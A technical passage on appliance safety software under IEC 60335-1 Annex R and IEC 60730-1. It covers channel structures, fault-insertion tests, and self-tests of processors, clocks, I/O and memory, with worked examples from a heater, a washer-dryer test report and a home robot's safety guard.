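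In step 4, assessors sometimes count the same protection twice. If two software limits read the same temperature sensor and it comes loose from the heating element, neither limit protects against the fault, because both will read a low temperature. Two independent sensors don't help much if both limits use the same relay and its contacts weld shut. An assessor can check for this by tracing each protection from its sensor to the part that removes the power and marking any parts that the protections share.

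Finally, a class can become wrong after the assessment. Under the 2007 sheet, the assessor repeats the evaluation and relevant tests if the manufacturer modifies the software in a way that could influence the results for protective electronic circuits. A hardware change can also affect the class. If a purchasing department removes the fan heater's cut-out, the software limit goes from Class B to Class C under the sheet, even though the code is the same. The record for each function should therefore name the other protection that its class depends on, so that anyone who changes that part knows to check the class again.

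## Choosing one channel or two, and proving the choice under faults

Once a function has a class, the designer decides how many channels to give it. A channel is a complete path from input through processing to output. In the fan heater, it runs from the temperature sensor through the microcontroller to the relay that disconnects the element. A second channel means buying most of those parts twice, so designers prefer one where they can. The standards permit a single channel even for Class C if something else checks it.

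The class determines how many faults the design must tolerate. According to Intertek, a Class B function must tolerate a single fault, and a Class C function must also tolerate a second one. Tolerating a fault means staying safe, even if the appliance stops working, as when a heater shuts down permanently at its first fault.

### The permitted structures

Clause R.2.1.1 of IEC 60335-1 has a list of structures for each of the two fault tables in Annex R. DEKRA's *Test Report IEC 60335-2-7, IEC 60335-2-11* (2023), a testing company's record of a Hisense washer-dryer, includes both.

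Software that must control the faults in Table R.1, which roughly means Class B, can run in:

- a single channel with functional test
- a single channel with periodic self-test
- two channels without comparison

Software that must control the faults in Table R.2, roughly Class C, can run in:

- a single channel with periodic self-test and monitoring
- two identical channels with comparison
- two different channels with comparison

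DEKRA used the fifth edition of the standard, with its 2013 and 2016 amendments. The sixth edition revised parts of Annex R, so a designer using that edition should check its R.2.1.1 before choosing a structure. The options for Class C have probably not changed much, since in May 2026 Intertek still described a choice between two channels and a reliable single channel with independent monitoring. For a control assessed under IEC 60730-1:2022, clause 3.16 of that standard defines the structures.

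Clause 22.46 determines which list applies to an appliance. In the edition DEKRA used, Table R.1 applies by default to a programmable protective electronic circuit, and Table R.2 applies only if a part 2 requires it. DEKRA's engineer wrote "Part 2 only requires table R.1" beside that clause.

The force limit on the home robot's arm is Class C under the 2007 interpretation sheet, but a part 2 for vacuum cleaners is unlikely to call for Table R.2 in an arm. Under this default, a manufacturer could follow the fifth edition exactly and still give the force limit a Table R.1 structure. The stricter Table R.2 structure is the better choice, since the committees that wrote the parts 2 were not thinking about arms.

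### How each structure finds a fault

In a functional test, the software feeds a known value into the function and checks the result before using the function. A fan heater's microcontroller might connect a fixed resistor corresponding to 150 °C in place of the temperature sensor and check that the program switches the heater off. This costs almost nothing, but a fault that appears a minute after the test stays hidden until the next one, which may be the next time someone uses the heater.

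A periodic self-test repeats such checks while the appliance is running. If it runs every $T$ seconds, a fault that appears just after one check may go undetected for almost $T$ seconds. Shortening the interval reduces this delay but uses more processor time.

A processor that tests itself may never reach the self-test if its program counter has jumped to the wrong place. Monitoring addresses this with a separate circuit. For example, a watchdog chip with its own clock cuts the power unless the processor sends the right signals in the right order and at the right times, which a crashed processor is unlikely to keep doing.

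Two channels without comparison work independently, and either can remove the power. If one fails, the other still protects the user, but the failure goes undetected, as in the heater with two relays in series. Surviving a first fault is enough for Class B, but the appliance can then run for the rest of its life with only one working channel, and a fault in that channel could lead to a fire.

In a two-channel design with comparison, the channels exchange their results, and a disagreement cuts the power. The comparison doesn't show which channel is right, but in a heater that doesn't matter, because turning it off is safe either way.

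| Structure | Extra cost | Longest wait before detection | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, functional test | Very little | Until the next test, often the next start | A fault that appears during operation |
| One channel, periodic self-test | Processor time | One test interval | A processor that no longer runs its tests |
| Two channels, no comparison | A second path to the power switch | No limit | A hidden failure followed by a second one |
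| One channel, self-test and monitoring | Processor time and a monitoring circuit | One test interval, often less for timing faults | A fault that neither the tests nor the monitor cover |
| Two identical channels, comparison | A second processor and usually a second sensor | One comparison interval, often milliseconds | The same design error in both |
| Two different channels, comparison | A second processor and a second development project | One comparison interval, often milliseconds | An error in the shared specification |

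The last column matters more than it may seem to. Say each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing over ten years and nothing checks either of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. But now let one failure in fifty have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as water on the circuit board. The chance of that alone is $0.01 / 50 = 0.0002$, which is twice as large. The total is about 3 in 10,000, and a third channel on the same board would barely reduce it. The designer would do better to move one channel to another board.

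Different chips with different programs reduce some of these shared weaknesses, because the same chip defect or programming slip is unlikely to occur in both. But they can't correct the specification. If it contains the washing machine's mistaken twenty-second delay, both channels will unlock the door too early, and the comparison will show perfect agreement. (Comparing two learned policies has the opposite problem as well, since both can run correctly and still command different movements.)

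Clause R.2.2.1 deals with a small version of the same weakness. Designers sometimes keep two copies of an important number in one memory chip and compare them. If one of the chip's data lines sticks at 1, the same bit reads as 1 in both copies, so two corrupted copies can agree. The clause therefore requires the second copy to be in a different format, commonly with every bit inverted. The two copies should then differ in every position, so a stuck line can be detected because it makes them match in one.

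### Moving the protection into hardware

If a circuit without software provides the protection, no software evaluation is needed for it. The bimetal cut-out is the oldest example, but electronic circuits can do the same. UL's *Test Report IEC 60335-1* (2018) describes one such circuit, Power Integrations' BridgeSwitch family of motor-driver chips.

Each chip feeds one coil of a motor and briefly interrupts the feed when the current exceeds a limit. The designer sets the limit with external resistors. On the 3-ampere model, 44.2 kilohms sets it to 3 amperes and 100 kilohms sets it to 1.5. This path has no program that could crash or contain a mistake. UL evaluated the interruption as a Class B hardware control function with "no software dependency" and considered the chip suitable for protecting a motor that stalls, loses a phase or is overloaded.

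To see what happens when the chip's connections fail, the test engineers shorted every pin to its neighbours, disconnected each pin in turn, and forced the logic pins high and low. They used three chips on a reference board with a representative motor.

A washing-machine manufacturer can't simply copy this result into its own file. UL issued the report for information only, and the tests did not necessarily follow the rules of the certification scheme. UL considered only the current protection and left immunity to electromagnetic disturbance to be evaluated in the finished appliance. The resistors are also now part of the protection, so a resistor of the wrong value changes the limit.

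The same idea could help with the robot. A motor's current largely determines its torque, so a hardware current limit would cap how hard each joint can push, whatever the learned policy commands. But a limit that keeps the motor's windings cool may allow far more force than a hand can bear, and the designer cannot lower it below what the robot needs to do its work. Holding a 2-kilogram pan half a metre from the shoulder joint takes about 10 newton-metres of torque, enough to push against a person's hand at that distance with about 20 newtons.

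### Separating software on one chip

Most appliances need some software, but the designer can keep the safety-related part small. In a washing machine, the program that draws the display may share a chip and its memory with the program that limits the temperature. Suppose the memory has room for a ten-character message, followed by a cell that contains the temperature limit of 90 °C. If a translator supplies an eleven-letter word ending in "z", the "z", which is stored as the number 122, overwrites the limit and raises it to 122 °C.

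Unless something stops the display program from interfering with the temperature limit, an assessor has to examine both equally carefully. Partitioning is one way to stop it. In the 2025 amendment, IEC says partitioning helps prevent unintentional execution and memory corruption when safety and non-safety modules share a component. Partitioning can also replace separate processors. IEC gives the example of one microprocessor with "properly separated routines, dedicated memory, timing and error checking". The amendment also replaces "separation" in clause 22.62 with the defined term "software separation", so the definition now affects a requirement.

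Dedicated memory usually depends on a memory protection unit, a part of the chip that blocks a program from writing outside its own area. The safety program sets up this unit at start-up and then locks it. When the display program tries to write its stray "z", the unit blocks the write and reports an error. The designer also has to check for ways around the unit. Many chips have a direct memory access controller, which copies data without the processor's help, and on some chips it can write to memory that the display program can't. Output pins need the same protection, because a display program that can reach the heater's pin can control the heater without corrupting any memory.

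Timing is the second requirement. A display program stuck in a loop can leave the safety program's memory untouched but still prevent it from running again. A timer can interrupt whatever is running and start the temperature check, say every tenth of a second. On many chips a program can disable interrupts, so the designer has to deny the display program that privilege. An external watchdog can detect when the check doesn't run.

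The two programs still have to exchange some data, because the user chooses the washing temperature on the display. The safety program can check that each request is within the permitted range, undamaged, and recent. A checksum, a number computed from the data, reveals damage, and a counter reveals a request that has stopped updating. If a check fails, the safety program turns the heater off.

If the evidence for these barriers is good, the assessor can concentrate on the safety program and the barriers. The barriers are safety-related, so the assessment should also cover faults in the memory protection unit. If the evidence is weak, the assessor has to evaluate the whole program, as they would without the barriers.

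The robot's learned policy and guard already run on separate processors, which can keep the policy's millions of weights and full operating system out of a Class C evaluation. But the guard may still depend on the policy's processor for information. If it gets the arm's speed in a message from that processor, the speed can be wrong even when the message's checksum and counter are correct. The guard needs its own speed sensor, or at least a direct connection to one that the policy's processor cannot alter.

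### From a failed relay driver to a safe state

Whichever structure the designer chooses must detect a fault before it hurts someone. The time available depends on the hazard. A heater is a convenient example because it warms up at a fairly steady rate.

Take a 1,300-watt heater whose metal and surroundings need 650 joules to warm by 1 °C. It warms by $1300 / 650 = 2$ °C per second. The microcontroller normally switches it off at 80 °C, and the nearby plastic becomes unsafe at 120 °C. After the power goes off, heat stored in the element adds another 6 °C. The time available after the failed switch-off is therefore

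$$t = \frac{120 - 80 - 6}{2} = 17 \text{ seconds}$$

Two relays are in series with the heater, each with its own driver, a transistor that amplifies the microcontroller's signal. Every half second, the microcontroller checks whether there is voltage across the heater and compares the result with its command. To avoid shutting down because of brief electrical noise, it acts only after two mismatches in a row.

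| Time | Event | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| −10 s | The first relay's driver fails and holds the relay closed | 60 °C |
| 0 s | The microcontroller commands the heater off, but it stays on | 80 °C |
| 0.5 s | First mismatch between command and voltage | 81 °C |
| 1.0 s | Second mismatch; the microcontroller commands the second relay to open | 82 °C |
| 1.02 s | The second relay opens and the heater loses power | 82 °C |
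| Some seconds later | The stored heat has spread and the temperature peaks | 88 °C |

The driver fails ten seconds before this method could detect it. During that time the heater is supposed to be on, so the command and the voltage agree. The delay is harmless here, but it means the designer has to count time both from when the part breaks and from when the fault begins to matter.

The control uses about one of the 17 seconds available. A functional test at the start of each wash would not have caught this fault in time, because the next test might be a day away.

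This timeline works only if the second relay opens. If it had already welded shut undetected, the heater reaches 120 °C twenty seconds after the failed switch-off, and the microcontroller can only sound an alarm. A Class B design does not have to stay safe with both faults. For Class C, the microcontroller could test both relays at every start by closing one at a time and checking that the heater has no voltage. This would detect a welded relay while the other still worked. A bimetal cut-out would also break the circuit.

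### Faults on the test bench

The manufacturer first writes a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part of the circuit can fail and what would follow. In Intertek's account of an Annex H evaluation, the laboratory then inserts faults into a real control to check whether the analysis was correct.

For appliances, clause 19.11.2 of IEC 60335-1 lists the faults to apply. In the edition DEKRA used, they are:

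- a) a short circuit across functional insulation, if the spacing is below the required minimum
- b) an open circuit at the terminals of any component
- c) a short circuit of a capacitor, unless it complies with IEC 60384-14
- d) a short circuit between any two terminals of an electronic component other than an integrated circuit
- e) failure of a triac, a switch for alternating current, so that it conducts in only one direction
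- f) failure of a microprocessor or other integrated circuit
- g) failure of an electronic power switching device

The engineer runs the appliance at its rated voltage under normal conditions and applies these faults one at a time, by soldering a wire across a transistor, cutting a copper track, or holding one of the microcontroller's pins at the wrong voltage. Clause 19.11.1 exempts circuits of no more than 15 watts if nobody relies on them for protection. A display's backlight is usually exempt, but a circuit that limits temperature is not, however little power it uses.

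Clause 19.11.3 sets a harder test for protective circuits, in which the engineer repeats the relevant abnormal-operation test with a fault in the protective circuit. To test a motor's overload protection, for example, the engineer locks the rotor so that the motor can't turn, and then shorts a transistor in the circuit that is supposed to detect this. The standard calls this a single fault, although the appliance has both a locked rotor and a shorted transistor.

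Clause 19.14 sets a separate test for relays. The engineer short-circuits the contacts to simulate them welding together, and runs the appliance. A relay that only energises the appliance for normal use is exempt.

A Class C assessment under IEC 60730-1 also considers a second fault. A circuit with 40 possible faults has $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ pairs of faults. Good fault detection reduces the number to test, because the assessor doesn't normally need to add a second fault if the first leads to a shutdown that the control maintains. If 37 of the 40 faults lead to such a shutdown and the other three go undetected while the control keeps running, only the 114 pairs that include at least one of those three remain. The failure analysis can exclude many of these.

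### Disturbances

Electromagnetic disturbances are a separate part of the test because they can disrupt a circuit even when none of its components is faulty. They can also reach both channels at the same instant, and if two identical channels then produce the same error, comparing them may not reveal it.

Clause 19.11.4 has seven tests of this kind. The laboratory applies electrostatic discharges (like the spark from a finger after someone crosses a carpet), radio waves, fast bursts of pulses, voltage surges, radio-frequency currents injected into the cables, dips and interruptions in the supply, and unwanted signals on the mains. The surges reach 2,000 volts between the supply lines and 4,000 volts between a line and earth.

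According to Intertek, the laboratory checks the safety functions before and after these tests, and in more than one state. A spark that has no effect on a running heater might still restart one that has shut down because of a fault, if it resets the microcontroller and erases the record of that fault. Clause 19.11.4 therefore applies the disturbances to an appliance after its protective electronic circuit has operated.

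Another test, 19.11.4.8, lowers the supply voltage until the appliance stops responding. Afterwards the appliance must continue normally or wait for someone to restart it by hand. This catches a processor that only partly shuts down in a power cut and resumes at the wrong point in its program.

### The record of a washer-dryer

DEKRA's report on the Hisense machine is 157 pages long, and nearly all of it is a table. Each row has a requirement, a space for remarks, and a verdict of P for pass, F for fail or N/A for not applicable. The laboratory tested the machine between 8 and 15 February 2023. The four models to be approved differed only in colour, so it tested the white one.

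The door lock shows how one hazard appears throughout the record. If the drum stores more than 1,500 joules or its rim moves faster than 20 metres per second, clause 20.104 requires that nobody be able to open the door while the drum turns at more than 60 revolutions per minute. A drum with a 25-centimetre radius reaches that rim speed at about 760 revolutions per minute, which an ordinary spin cycle exceeds.

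1. The engineer runs the machine and pulls on the door with a specified force.
2. If an electronic circuit keeps the door locked, the engineer repeats the test with faults a) to g), one at a time.
3. The engineer repeats it again with radio waves and with injected currents.
4. If the circuit is programmable, the software must control the faults in Table R.1 and pass the evaluation in Annex R.

DEKRA recorded a pass at each step. The door and its interlock also had to withstand 13,000 openings and closings because the machine can dry clothes. The requirement is 10,000 for a machine that only washes.

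However, the engineer runs the door test with an empty drum. An empty drum generally stops sooner than one full of wet towels, so the mistaken twenty-second delay could pass steps 1 to 3. The evaluation in step 4 would reveal the mistake only if someone questioned where the twenty seconds came from.

In Annex R, DEKRA entered P for a single channel with functional test and for a single channel with periodic self-test, and N/A for two channels without comparison. It added no remarks beside these verdicts, so a reader needs the manufacturer's software documents to find out how often the self-tests run or how long the machine takes to respond.

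The laboratory carried out two of the seven disturbance tests in clause 19.11.4, those for radio waves and injected currents. It left out the other five on the grounds that no unsafe operation was possible, citing a numbered ruling and the door clauses. This argument is reasonable for a machine in standby. But the row for disturbances after a protective electronic circuit has operated is also marked N/A, without a remark, even though the engineer wrote elsewhere that such a circuit protected the main motor from overload. There may be a good reason, such as an exemption for the motor test concerned, but a reader has to ask the laboratory for it.

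After each fault, the engineer checks the result against clause 19.13. The machine must not emit flames, molten metal, or hazardous amounts of poisonous or ignitable gas. Temperatures must stay within limits, the insulation must withstand a high-voltage test, and the laundry must not char or glow. There must also be no dangerous malfunction. The engineer can check the other requirements by measuring or looking, but checking for a dangerous malfunction requires knowing which operations would be dangerous.

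### The robot's guard on the bench

A laboratory could test the home robot's guard the same way. The robot would carry a pan of water at its highest permitted speed while an engineer shorted the transistor that cuts the drive power, disconnected the speed sensor, or stopped the guard's clock. In each case the arm should stop and its brake should hold the pan level or nearly level.

The robot has much less time than the heater. If a motor controller fails and drives the arm towards someone at 0.25 metres per second, a guard that waits for two half-second checks would let the arm travel 25 centimetres. To keep the travel before power-off to 1 centimetre, the guard must cut power within 0.04 seconds. A relay may need half of that to open, which leaves about 0.02 seconds to detect the fault and trigger the relay.

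A fault inside the guard is less urgent in one respect, because it harms nobody until the arm needs stopping. A washing machine rarely needs its guard to act, so a self-test interval of several seconds may be short enough. The robot's learned policy can make a stop necessary at any moment, which is a strong reason to give the guard two channels with comparison, even if clause 22.46 would accept less.

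In all of these tests, an engineer first breaks or disturbs something, so working through faults a) to g) gives the engineer no reason to stage the accident with the soup and the toddler.

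## Testing the processor, clock, inputs and outputs

A single-channel control relies largely on self-tests to find a failing part before the failure hurts someone. The table of acceptable measures in IEC 60730-1, now Table H.2, covers both Class B and Class C. It appears as Table H.1 in some Microchip documentation. IEC 60335-1 splits the measures between Table R.1 and the stricter Table R.2.

### How to read the tables

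Each row of Table R.1 names a component, a fault it can have, and the acceptable measures for detecting that fault. DEKRA's report on the Hisense washer-dryer includes the table with the manufacturer's choices filled in. The version below is shortened and leaves out the memory rows.

| Component | Fault | Acceptable measures | Hisense's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Stuck-at | Functional test, or periodic self-test using a static memory test or a parity bit | Static memory test |
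| Program counter | Stuck-at | Functional test, periodic self-test, time-slot monitoring or logical monitoring | Functional test and periodic self-test |
| Interrupts | None, or too many | Functional test or time-slot monitoring | Time-slot monitoring |
| Clock | Wrong frequency | Frequency monitoring or time-slot monitoring | Both |
| Communication, data | Hamming distance 3 | Redundant bits, checksum, repeated transfer or protocol test | Parity in two directions |
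| Communication, timing | Wrong time or wrong order | Several, including scheduled transmission | Scheduled transmission |
| Inputs and outputs | Faults a) to g) of clause 19.11.2 | Plausibility check | Doubled output and feedback signals |
| Analogue multiplexer | Wrong address | Plausibility check | Plausibility check and test pattern |

If a row lists several measures, the manufacturer needs only one. Time-slot monitoring means checking that an event happens within its allotted time. The table gives no time limit for detecting a fault, but clause R.2.2.5 sets one in general terms. A washing machine must detect a fault before that fault impairs compliance with requirements such as those for abnormal operation and the door lock.

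A stuck-at fault is an open circuit or a signal that no longer changes. Suppose a register holds a temperature of 75 °C as the binary number 01001011. If the second bit from the left sticks at 0, the register reads 00001011, which is 11 °C, and the program keeps heating water that is already hot.

A DC fault can be a stuck-at fault or a short circuit between signal lines. Suppose the lines for the second and third bits touch, and both read 0 whenever either should. The number 75 becomes 11 again, but 96, which is 01100000, still reads correctly because both bits are 1. A test that writes all zeros and then all ones finds every stuck bit but misses this short, because the test always gives the two lines the same value.

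For registers, Table R.1 requires only the stuck-at fault, while Class C requires the DC fault. Class C also covers components that Table R.1 leaves void, such as the circuits that decode instructions and the comparators that check one channel against another. A Class C function may have no other protection behind it, so even an unusual fault in the processor can lead directly to an accident. A system with two channels and comparison still needs tests, because clause R.2.2.2 requires additional means of detecting any faults that the comparison would miss.

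### Registers

The usual register test writes a pattern, reads it back, and then does the same with the opposite pattern:

```
block interrupts
for each register R:
    save the contents of R
    for each pattern in 01010101..., 10101010...:
        write the pattern to R
        if R does not equal the pattern: enter safe state
    restore the contents of R
allow interrupts
```

Each bit has to hold both a 0 and a 1, so a stuck bit fails one of the two comparisons. Neighbouring bits always have opposite values, so the test also finds a short between them. It misses a short between bits two places apart, which have the same value in both patterns. The test is good enough for Class B but not for Class C.

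The test can also miss a fault in how the processor selects a register. If an instruction meant for register 4 reaches register 5 instead, the processor may write and read the same wrong register and find the right pattern. The start-up test in *Guidelines for obtaining UL/CSA/IEC 60730-1/60335-1 Class B certification* (2023), an application note from the chip maker STMicroelectronics, therefore includes a "ramp pattern" that puts a different number in each of thirteen registers. Two registers that share an address then can't both read correctly.

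A register test works best on permanent faults. A momentary bit flip is usually gone by the next test, but the program may already have used the wrong value. STMicroelectronics acknowledges that software tests detect few such transient faults because they run much less often than hardware checks. Its library partly compensates by storing each safety-critical variable with an inverted copy and comparing the two before each use.

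### The program counter

If a bit of the program counter sticks, the processor can no longer reach some of its instructions. One test places small routines at addresses that together set every relevant bit to both 0 and 1. The program calls each routine and checks that it returns the number unique to that routine. But a processor with a damaged program counter may never reach the test, so many designs replace or supplement it with monitoring.

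A window watchdog resets the processor if the program's signal, called a refresh, comes too late or too early. Suppose the main loop normally takes 10 milliseconds and the watchdog accepts a refresh only between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the last one. A program that hangs will miss the window, and so will one that skips half its work and sends its refresh after 5 milliseconds.

STMicroelectronics uses two watchdogs, a window watchdog that runs from the main oscillator and another that runs from a slow internal oscillator. The program can't turn the second one off once it has started. At start-up, the library confirms that both work by letting each in turn reset the chip, then checking the record of what caused the resets. The standard doesn't require this test.

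Logical monitoring uses numbered steps to check that a program did its tasks in the right order, which a watchdog can't do. In STMicroelectronics' method, one counter starts at 0 and a second starts at the largest number the register can hold. In the company's example, the main program adds 5 to the first counter before calling a test, and the test adds 7 when it begins. When the test ends, it subtracts 7 from the second counter, and the main program then subtracts 5. If all four steps happen, the first counter rises by 12 and the second falls by 12, so their sum is unchanged. If the test stops halfway, the second counter, and so the sum, is 7 too high.

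If the program skips the call entirely, the counters still add up to the right sum, so the library also compares them with their expected values. Even then, logical monitoring shows only that the processor passed certain points in order, so a routine that calculates the wrong temperature but reaches its last line will pass.

### Interrupts

An interrupt makes the processor pause its current work and run a short routine, for instance when a timer reaches zero. If the interrupts stop, the temperature check may never run again. If they come too often, the processor may have no time left for anything else. A simple test counts them:

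```
on each timer interrupt, expected every 1 ms:
    count = count + 1

every 100 ms, timed by a different clock:
    n = count - previous_count
    previous_count = count
    if n < 95 or n > 105: enter safe state
```

The interrupts and the check must be timed by different clocks, because if one slow clock times both, both run late and the count is still 100. The test doesn't detect an interrupt that arrives on time but runs the wrong routine. STMicroelectronics recommends sending all unused interrupts to a common error routine, so that an unexpected one is detected.

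Limits are harder to set for interrupts that depend on movement. A wheel sensor on the home robot might cause 200 interrupts a second while the robot drives and none while it charges. Fixed limits wide enough for both would never detect a dead sensor, so the limits have to vary with the wheel's commanded speed.

### The clock

A program can't detect a slow clock using that same clock, so it needs an independent reference. An appliance plugged into the wall can use the mains frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in much of the world.

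Suppose a timer in the microcontroller ticks one million times a second. During one mains cycle it should count

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{50} = 20{,}000 \text{ ticks}$$

The designer allows for a mains frequency between 49 and 51 Hz and a clock error of up to 2%. The lowest and highest counts for a healthy clock are then

$$\frac{980{,}000}{51} \approx 19{,}216 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}020{,}000}{49} \approx 20{,}816$$

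Limits of 19,000 and 21,000 would leave a little room on each side. The program might wait for three bad counts in a row, because electrical noise can look like the start of a new cycle.

If the clock runs at half speed, the timer counts 10,000 ticks per cycle, and the program detects the fault in less than a tenth of a second. Without this check, a program that turns off a heater after 600 million ticks would do so after twenty minutes instead of ten. Every other software time limit would double as well. The robot's guard would take 0.04 seconds to detect a runaway arm instead of about 0.02. The relay would still take another 0.02 seconds, so the arm would travel 1.5 centimetres instead of 1.

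Half speed is a useful test case because the only faults Table R.1 lists for a quartz-controlled clock are harmonics and subharmonics, which are multiples and fractions of the correct frequency. Fairly wide limits are enough to catch these faults.

The clock test can miss a fault in an appliance sold in both 50 Hz and 60 Hz countries. On a 60 Hz supply, the correct count is about 16,667. If the program accepts either the 50 Hz or the 60 Hz count at any time, a clock running at five-sixths of its proper speed on a 50 Hz supply will pass, and a ten-minute heating period will last twelve minutes. The designer can avoid this by setting the mains frequency in the factory or by comparing the clock with a second oscillator at start-up.

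A robot running on its battery can't check its clock against the mains frequency. STMicroelectronics instead compares the main clock with the slow internal oscillator, using one to drive a timer and the other to start and stop the count. The comparison doesn't show which clock is wrong, but the control can enter its safe state either way. The slow oscillator may be several percent off, so this method detects a clock running at half speed but can miss a 3% drift.

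### Inputs and outputs

Chip makers can't write complete tests for inputs and outputs because the correct reading depends on the appliance. Microchip's *Class B Requirements* gives this as the reason the company's library can't cover every row of the table.

The usual way to test an output is to read it back, as the heater control does when it checks the voltage across its element. DEKRA's record shows two controls on Hisense's door-lock output, and feedback signals for the lock's position, the water level and the drum speed. Read-back is most useful when the measurement is taken close to the hazard. If the microcontroller measures only its own pin, it won't detect a relay whose contacts have welded shut.

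For an input, the software checks whether the reading is plausible. A range check is enough to reject a reading of 300 °C in a washing machine. A loose sensor that reads 30 °C needs a different check, because 30 °C is a normal temperature. STMicroelectronics suggests checking that the temperature changes after the heater switches on. If the heater should warm the water by 10 °C in a given time and the sensor shows a rise of only 1 °C, something is wrong. But if a sensor always reads 5 °C too low, its readings will rise and fall as expected and pass both checks. Comparing it with a second sensor would reveal the error.

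Analogue inputs usually share one converter. A switch called a multiplexer connects the converter to each signal in turn, and if it selects the wrong one, the program may take the motor's current for the water temperature. A reference voltage helps to test both parts. A 12-bit converter with a range of 3.3 volts should read a 1.2-volt reference as

$$\frac{1.2}{3.3} \times 4095 \approx 1489$$

If the range has fallen to 3.0 volts, the converter reads 1638 instead. A multiplexer stuck on the temperature sensor will usually give a wrong number too, but not if the sensor's output happens to be near 1.2 volts. A second reference at a different voltage would catch that case.

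A broken wire can also produce a believable voltage. To detect this, STMicroelectronics suggests briefly connecting a resistor inside the chip to pull the input voltage up or down. A connected sensor will generally hold the voltage near its original value, but if the wire is broken, the voltage will shift. This test could be valuable on the robot's arm, where a disconnected speed sensor may read zero, as it would with the arm at rest. The guard can also check whether the joint's position has changed while the measured speed stayed at zero.

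### Communication

Messages between processors can arrive damaged, late, twice or in the wrong order. Table R.1 lists the fault for damaged data as "Hamming distance 3". The Hamming distance between two messages is the number of bits in which they differ. If all valid messages differ from one another in at least three bits, an error in one or two bits can't turn one valid message into another.

Hisense uses parity in two directions. An extra bit for each byte makes the number of ones in that byte even, and an extra byte at the end does the same for each bit position across the whole message. If two bits flip in one byte, that byte's parity still looks correct, but the extra byte reveals an error at both positions. Four flipped bits can still go undetected if two are in one byte and two are at the same positions in another.

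Parity and checksums can't detect an old message that arrives intact, so messages also need a sequence number. If the robot's large processor freezes while its communication circuit keeps repeating the last speed command, the motor controller can reject the copies because their number hasn't advanced. A timeout detects when messages stop arriving. With 50 messages a second and a 60-millisecond timeout, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 1.5 centimetres before the motor controller began to stop it.

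### Self-test libraries from chip makers

Most manufacturers don't have to write the processor tests themselves, because chip makers supply them. Renesas offers Class B sample programs for its RL78, RX and RA microcontroller families, and Class C programs for RA. Microchip's and STMicroelectronics' libraries both have separate start-up and run-time tests.

The tests differ between start-up and operation mostly because full tests take longer and can damage data. At start-up nothing is moving or heating yet, so STMicroelectronics runs the full tests of the processor, watchdogs, clock and both memories before the main program begins. During operation it uses shorter tests and checks memory in small pieces, by default every 10 milliseconds. It also leaves some register tests out of the run-time set and covers those registers indirectly, for example by checking a marked area of memory to see whether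 the stack, which holds the program's temporary data, has overflowed.

The same application note gives typical run times for fourteen chip families. The start-up clock test takes 0.34 to 1.6 milliseconds, and the full working-memory test takes 3.8 to 36 milliseconds. One step of the run-time memory test takes 1.4 to 30 microseconds. These figures are rough guides, since they depend on the chip, the compiler and the amount of memory.

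STMicroelectronics' newer *STM32C5 series UL/CSA/IEC 60730-1/60335-1 self-test library user guide* (2026) gives the results in clock cycles. Dividing these by the clock speed of 144 MHz gives the times below.

| Test | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor registers, stack pointers and status register | 11,548 | 80 microseconds |
| Program memory, 1 kilobyte | 7,754 | 54 microseconds |
| Working memory, 128 bytes | 13,033 | 91 microseconds |
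| Working memory, 131 kilobytes | 11,336,646 | 79 milliseconds |

Running the first three tests every 10 milliseconds would use a little over 2% of the processor's time. But at 128 bytes per step, a full pass through 131 kilobytes of working memory would take about ten seconds. A designer who needs a faster result can test the safety-critical part of the memory more often or reduce its size.

STMicroelectronics says a washing machine may not need some of the run-time tests, because its owner switches it on for each wash, so the start-up tests run often enough. The appliance manufacturer has to agree this with the test institute. This reasoning doesn't apply to a home robot that stays on for weeks and charges between jobs, so its guard needs either run-time tests or a scheduled restart while the arm is parked.

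A manufacturer that uses a self-test library still has to supply some tests itself. STMicroelectronics excludes the tests for interrupts, communication, and analogue and digital signals from its package because they depend on the application. It also says that a certification body must always verify the final implementation. VDE, a German testing institute, assessed a set of self-test routines against Table R.1 but said that its report doesn't entitle anyone to use the VDE certification mark.

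The processor that runs the learned policy may have no such library. One STMicroelectronics chip family combines a small Cortex-M4 core with a larger Cortex-A7, which can run a full operating system. According to the *STM32MP1 series UL/CSA/IEC 60730-1/60335-1 self-test library user guide*, the library covers the Cortex-M4 but not the Cortex-A7 or any interference between the two. A robot maker could put the guard on the small core, but would then have to show separately that the large core can't disturb it, which is easier to show if the guard runs on a separate microcontroller.

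### Mistakes that disable a test

A common mistake is to refresh the watchdog from a timer interrupt. If the main program gets stuck in a loop, the interrupt may keep refreshing the watchdog for hours, even though the program is no longer checking the temperature. STMicroelectronics refreshes its watchdogs in one place in the main loop, after the run-time tests have passed.

An optimising compiler can remove a test from the program. If a programmer writes 01010101 to a variable and then checks that it still contains 01010101, the compiler may treat the check as always true and delete it. The test remains in the source code, so a reviewer who reads only the source will not notice the deletion. In C, marking the variable as `volatile` makes the compiler perform each read and write. For processor registers, STMicroelectronics writes the tests in assembly language, which gives direct control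 over the instructions. The developer should also inspect the compiled program, especially after changing compiler settings.

An interrupt can spoil a register test while it is running. The worst case is the stack pointer, which holds the address where the processor saves its work when an interrupt arrives. If it contains a test pattern at the time, the processor may overwrite unrelated data. STMicroelectronics' 2026 library therefore blocks most interrupts during the stack-pointer test, for up to 834 clock cycles at a time, or about 6 microseconds. Its memory test blocks them for up to 9 microseconds. A developer can turn this protection off to improve response times, but the library may then report false errors or miss real ones.

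Sometimes a test detects a fault but the response to it fails. In STMicroelectronics' 2023 package, the routine that runs after a failed test is by default little more than an empty loop that waits for a watchdog to reset the chip. The product's manufacturer has to add the code that turns off the heater or applies the robot's brake. The 2026 library can return a false failure on request, so a developer can trigger one in the register test while the arm is holding a pan of water and check whether the brake engages.

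## Testing working memory and program memory

A microcontroller with 32 kilobytes of working memory has 262,144 bits, any of which may hold part of a temperature limit or a motor speed. The contents of working memory change constantly, so the software has no fixed values to check them against, but it can test the memory by writing patterns and reading them back. Program memory shouldn't change during use, so the software can compute a checksum of its contents and compare it with the one the manufacturer computed in the factory. The standards call working memory "variable" memory and program memory "invariable" memory.

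### How working memory fails

Most microcontrollers use static RAM as working memory. Each bit has its own cell, typically made of six transistors, and a circuit called the address decoder selects the cells that the processor wants to read or write. The Delft computer scientist van de Goor, in *Using March Tests to Test SRAMs*, an article from 1993, describes what can go wrong in both parts:

- Stuck bit: the cell always reads 0 or always reads 1.
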